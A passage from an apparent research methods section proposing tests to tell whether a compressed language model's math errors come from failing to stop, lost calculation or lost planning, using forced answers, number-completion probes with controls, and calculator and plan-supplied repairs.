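2. To detect failure to stop, raise the token limit fourfold. For answers that are still unfinished, insert the end-of-thinking marker and ask for a result. Report accuracy on all the problems, because accuracy among finished answers suffers from the selection effect.
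3. To detect lost calculation, cut the intact model's correct solutions just before a computed number and have the compressed model supply it. This extends the earlier one-digit test to real solutions. As controls, cut the solutions before copied numbers, and before ordinary words that the intact model finds equally hard to predict.
4. To detect lost planning, let the compressed model write the steps while a calculator fills in each result. If it still gets the problem wrong, calculation wasn't the only obstacle. Then give it the intact model's plan without the numbers. If it can now finish the solution, it had lost the ability to plan but could still calculate.

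A compressed model may fail more than one of these tests on the same problem, so researchers should also try the repairs together. If the model answers correctly only when given both a calculator and a plan, it has lost some of its ability to calculate and some of its ability to plan. Running the same tests on written logic puzzles and programs of similar length would show whether the damage is specific to mathematics.
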